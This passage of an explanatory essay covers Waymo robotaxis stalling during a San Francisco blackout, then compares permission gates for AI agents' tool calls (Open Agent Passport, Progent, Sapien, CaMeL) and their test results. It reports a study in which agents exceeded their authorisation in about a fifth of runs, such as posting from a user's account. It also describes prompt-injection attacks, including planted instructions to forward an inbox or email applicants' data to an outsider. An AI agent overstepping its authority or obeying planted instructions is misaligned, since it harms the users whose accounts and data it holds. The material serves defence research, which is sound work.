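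The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that many of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so the total overstates how often cars were stuck waiting for confirmation at dark lights.

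SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentages. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, which Waymo's filing doesn't mention. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

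A small delay became a large one because requests arrived faster than remote workers could answer them. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car, so suppose they can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. Almost every car gets a quick answer. If a blackout raises requests to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. Doubling the staff would only just keep up. Because the blackout caused many cars to send requests at once, staffing based on ordinary days was bound to fall short.

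Each wait also did more harm, because many stopped cars can block a street where one would be a nuisance. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car as independent. The expected-cost rule gives the wrong answer here if the owner works out C for a single car and applies it to a whole fleet.

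Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That is fair insofar as each car seems to have followed its design. But the design let a car wait in the road for as long as the answer took, and Waymo could have changed that regardless of how many people it employed.

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a region as having a blackout. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo director Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. In effect, one decision about the region replaces hundreds of separate approvals.

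This removes the queue, but also a check when the roads are unusual. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the light as a four-way stop would be wrong. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 to update their software, partly because of problems at junctions where people direct the traffic. There is no evidence that the blackout change caused those problems, but a regional permission is safe only if the cars can recognise the junctions where it doesn't apply.

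Another remedy, based on Simplex, is to make sure a car can always wait somewhere harmless. A car would approach a dark junction only if it still had a place to pull over, and would go there if its request went unanswered for, say, 20 seconds. Busy streets don't always have such a place, so this would not have prevented every stoppage. Waymo did tell its cars to pull over and park once it had paused the service, but by then the requests had been piling up for almost an hour.

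## Gates on AI agents' tool calls: designs and test results

A car's checker can use the same rule on every trip because hitting an obstacle is always wrong. An AI agent is harder to guard because the right action depends on what somebody asked for. Paying a customer $120 is correct if a supervisor requested that refund, but unauthorized if the supervisor only wanted a summary of the day's email.

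Agents differ from ordinary programs in two ways that matter here. First, an agent chooses its steps while it runs, so the person granting a permission often can't say in advance which actions the job will need. Second, the text an agent reads can change what it does, since the model may follow an instruction in a customer's email. Planting such an instruction on purpose is called prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang point out that information can guide an agent's decision without granting it any authority. For example, an agent can look up Alice's address in a company directory, but the directory entry doesn't authorize it to send her a confidential report.

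### How often agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions when no gate stops them. They developed 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes at least one listed action, whether or not any harm follows. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and tells the agent to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but it commits a violation if it posts there from the user's account.

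The study ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination, and extra reasoning effort made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. This goes too far, because they built the tasks from known failures and deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But their count could also be too low, because they didn't count overstepping that wasn't on a task's list of forbidden actions.

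Comparisons within the study are more informative. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a misleading but innocent message, than under planted instructions (23.5% versus 17.6%). A gate that only protects against attackers would therefore miss many oversteps. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though asking may not have caused the difference.

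### Fixed rules before each call

The simplest design has no model in the decision. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call, the harness sends the call to a decision point, which works through these steps:

1. Deny the call if the passport is not active.
2. Deny it if the passport does not list this kind of action.
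3. Find the policy for this kind of action, and deny the call if there is none.
4. Deny it if the identity checks behind the passport are weaker than the policy demands.
5. Compare the call's arguments with the limits, and deny it if it breaks any rule.
6. Otherwise, allow it.

The specification also lets a policy send a call to a person, but the reference software doesn't support this yet. The owner has to trust the decision software, the signing key, and the harness, which must run the check every time. An agent can't widen the policy, because people write and update it by hand. After a denial, the agent receives a reason code and an explanation. If the decision point is unavailable, the gate fails closed by default.

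Uchibeke tested the design in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which players tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a loose policy and in none of 879 under the strictest. But the strictest policy listed no permitted actions and set a limit of $0, so no transfer could have passed. The result shows that players couldn't persuade the gate as they had persuaded the model, but not that the gate can stop fraud while letting legitimate payments through. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the software and ran the contest.

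The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, mostly because of how the software started the checking program.

Progent uses a similar check, but a model writes the rules for each task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool, depending on the arguments. As in Cedar, forbid rules take precedence and the gate refuses anything that no rule covers. The model drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the two versions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

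A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes letting the agent read email and post to Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
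3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the posting rule to that name, and the change takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver identifies an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The owner chooses whether a person reviews each expansion or a setting accepts or refuses them all. When Progent blocks a call, it normally sends the agent the reason and a suggestion to try something else, but the owner can set it to stop the run or prompt the user instead.

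On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the number of tasks completed. In that test, Shi and colleagues had Progent accept every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee covers only changes that nobody has approved, so it couldn't stop any of these attacks, and the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do, but the experiments on approval prompts suggest that ordinary users would be less careful.

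*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues more generally that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

### A policy written before the agent reads anything

Progent's model can read untrusted text when it revises a policy. *Sapien*, which researchers at Google published in October 2026, tries to avoid this:

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model receives the user's request and the tools' documentation, and writes a policy for this task alone.
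2. The gate checks each call against the policy and the calls already made.
3. The policy can refer to facts that nobody has looked up yet. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", it can require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on last week's list.
4. If the request refers to another document, such as a to-do list, the policy leaves a gap. Once the agent has fetched the list, the policy model writes rules for the tasks on it.
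5. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document, the gate asks a model a yes-or-no question about those two texts. An attacker who fools this model still can't change the permitted recipient.

The owner has to trust the policy model, the user's request and the tools' documentation. Step 4 is the only way to add permissions during a task. It gives anyone who can edit the to-do list the same power as the user, but the user in effect chose this by telling the agent to follow the list.

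After a denial, the agent receives the condition that failed, including its code, and can try again. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, agents found an acceptable call within one retry after 84% of denials. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, only 31% of denied calls led to an allowed one. In the other cases, the gate had often blocked the only action that would complete the task.

Most tests plant an instruction and count how often the agent obeys it, so the result depends on the model's resistance as well as the gate's strength. Sapien's developers instead assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether any sequence of calls the policy allowed would achieve the attacker's goal. By this stricter standard, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, depending on the model, and 65% of 212 attacks in Toolathlon.

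A simple list that limited each task to the tools it needed blocked 83% to 87% of the AgentDojo attacks, so most of Sapien's success there came from withholding unnecessary tools. On Toolathlon, the list blocked only 32%, because those attacks misused tools that the tasks required. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on meaning, as when a permitted email had false contents.

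Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a gate. Some tasks failed because the policy model had predicted the data incorrectly. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the gate refused a legitimate booking.

Sapien slows tasks down, mainly because writing each policy takes time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548. AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds on average, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 without a gate. The fixed checks took less than a millisecond per step.

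### Tracking where each argument came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, separates the model that plans from the text that might mislead it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the process:

1. A "privileged" model receives the trusted request and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, and the privileged model never reads them.
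3. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as Bob's address from a set of messages, a "quarantined" model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels. It might refuse a payment if the recipient's name came from an untrusted email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) writes such a label as a pair, Sources × Readers. If a report combines salary data that only the personnel department may read with text from a public website, its label lists both sources and names the personnel department as the only permitted reader.

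A planted instruction can still change a value or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. The owner has to trust the user's request, the privileged model, the interpreter and any tools marked as reliable. Nobody can widen the plan while it runs. If a policy refuses a call, it returns a reason. Some related systems involve the user at this point. *PACE* (2026) describes one, RTBAS, which asks for confirmation when its automatic checks can't establish that a call is safe.

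CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before running any of it. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it sends that path back to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. CaMeLoT can therefore reject a plan that opens a security ticket and never closes it. An ordinary gate can't check this kind of liveness property in advance. Even with a sound plan, the ticket service may still fail.

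CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that each ran CaMeL. One read job applicants' details from a database, and the other sent a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database lost its untrusted label when it passed to the second agent as part of a request, so that agent treated it as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider.

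Peters-Gill and colleagues' version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. It stopped every attack in their tests. But they enabled no policies for arguments, so the tests covered attempts to change the agents' steps, not the recipient or amount within a legitimate step. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL and works at AI Sequrity Company.

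### Comparing the test results

The main results are below. The rows use different models and attacks, so they don't rank the designs.

| Gate | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9%, then 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%, then 1.7% | From 53% to 7% |
| Sapien | AgentDojo, four models | 100% by assumption, then 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 |
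| Sapien | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% by assumption, then 35% | Within 4% of the rate without a gate |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%, then 0% | From 53% to 0% |
| CaMeL in each agent | Multi-agent tests, five models | 12.9%, then 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL | Multi-agent tests, five models | 12.9%, then 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points fewer |

Gates perform much worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo because AgentDyn's tasks can't be planned in advance. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). All 60 AgentDyn tasks do, and all include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the buyer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models, because it fixes the program before the agent has read these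 instructions. Progent completed between 3% and 25%, while the same models without a gate completed between 10% and 60%. Progent's policy model often withheld tools that the agent later needed, because there were so many to choose from.

Three of AgentDyn's authors also developed DRIFT, a rival gate that did better than both. They used older models and told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which removed one way to recover from a refusal. Even so, CaMeL's failure follows from its design, and better planning would help only with tasks that have predictable steps. The gaps in Sapien's policy might make it better suited to open-ended tasks, but its developers didn't test it on AgentDyn.

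Low attack success rates are also becoming less informative. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without a gate. They warn that the benchmark's attacks may simply be too weak, because stronger attacks adapted to their targets have worked against every leading model tested. Sapien's method avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is fully hijacked.

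Bhattarai and Vu propose that a usable gate should block fewer than 5% of harmless actions, reduce task success by less than 10%, and decide in under 50 milliseconds. CaMeL misses the task-success target even with the two strongest models, whose success rates fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points in one of the multi-agent tests. Sapien meets that target but takes a minute or more to write many of its policies. The Open Agent Passport comes close to the 50-millisecond target, but Uchibeke's contest didn't measure how often it blocks legitimate work.

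### Can a fixed rule express what the user meant?

Bhattarai and Vu argue that only a deterministic gate outside the model can give a guarantee. The markers that label text as a system instruction are themselves text, so an attacker can imitate them. Training can make a model harder to fool, but it can't give the model unforgeable evidence of where its text came from. A second model that guards the first has the same weakness if it reads the same text. They add that a 5% success rate for attackers is too high when a single success can expose a company's passwords.

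Sapien's developers reply that no fixed rule can suit every request. If an agent handles both refunds and email summaries, a fixed policy has to permit payments during both tasks or forbid them during both. A spending limit reduces the damage but doesn't solve the problem. Each request needs its own rules, and only a model can write them fast enough, though it may misread the request.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Progent and most of Sapien's checks enforce their rules deterministically, so an agent can't bypass them by arguing. Errors enter earlier, when a model writes the rules. Sapien's first policy doesn't depend on untrusted text, so an attacker can exploit a mistake in it but can't cause one. People also make mistakes in policies, such as granting cloud applications excess permissions. But a person can review a fixed policy once and use it for years, whereas Sapien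 writes a new one for every task and nobody checks it.

Suppose a supervisor tells the shop's agent, "Refund Sam Lee $120 for the broken lamp." The shop has two customers called Sam Lee, and the agent picks the wrong one:

- **Open Agent Passport:** The refund policy that Uchibeke publishes checks the amount, currency and reason. All three are acceptable, so the gate allows the refund. The shop could add a rule that refunds must go to the card that paid for the order. This would stop a payment to a stranger's card, but not a refund on the other Sam Lee's order.
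- **Sapien:** The policy could require an order for a $120 lamp from a customer named Sam Lee. This catches the mistake unless both customers bought the lamp. Sapien's developers describe the same problem with a request to reply to Bob when the inbox contains emails from two Bobs.
- **CaMeL:** The order number comes from the shop's own database, so its label shows a trusted source and the refund passes. The label records where the number came from, but not whether it is the right one.

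Every gate worked correctly, but the refund went to the wrong customer. A better gate can't fix this, because the request didn't specify which Sam Lee the supervisor meant. If the supervisor had written "refund order 1042", a policy could have required that exact order number. Otherwise, the agent has to notice the ambiguity and ask.

Sapien and CaMeL both trust the person making the request, which creates another problem for the shop. If customers write to the agent directly, they may ask for money the shop doesn't owe. A policy that follows the request "refund my $450 order" would permit the refund even if it were fraudulent. The shop therefore needs rules that no request can change, such as a limit on refunds and a check that the customer returned the goods.

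Progent can combine the two approaches. An owner can write fixed rules that take priority, so the model's policy can't permit anything they forbid. This seems better than either approach alone, because a misread request can do no more damage than the fixed rules allow. But the evidence is limited, because Shi and colleagues used fixed rules in the AgentDojo test only to allow harmless reading tools, and so didn't measure how much fixed prohibitions would help.

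### Official guidance on agents

In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Uchibeke describes its three parts as industry-led standards, community-led protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The three parts set an agenda for developing standards but don't specify which actions an owner's gate should check.

The Linux Foundation, an industry body, hosts Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents work together. According to Uchibeke, its guide for businesses requires agents to "enforce appropriate authorization before performing sensitive actions" but doesn't specify how.

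Uchibeke wants standards bodies to adopt five more specific requirements: a machine-readable policy, a check outside the model before every tool call, verifiable credentials for agents, a tamper-evident log, and a rule that denies any call without a valid decision. These are sensible, although they closely match what Uchibeke's company offers. None of them requires the policy to be right, so the shop could meet all five and still refund the wrong Sam Lee.
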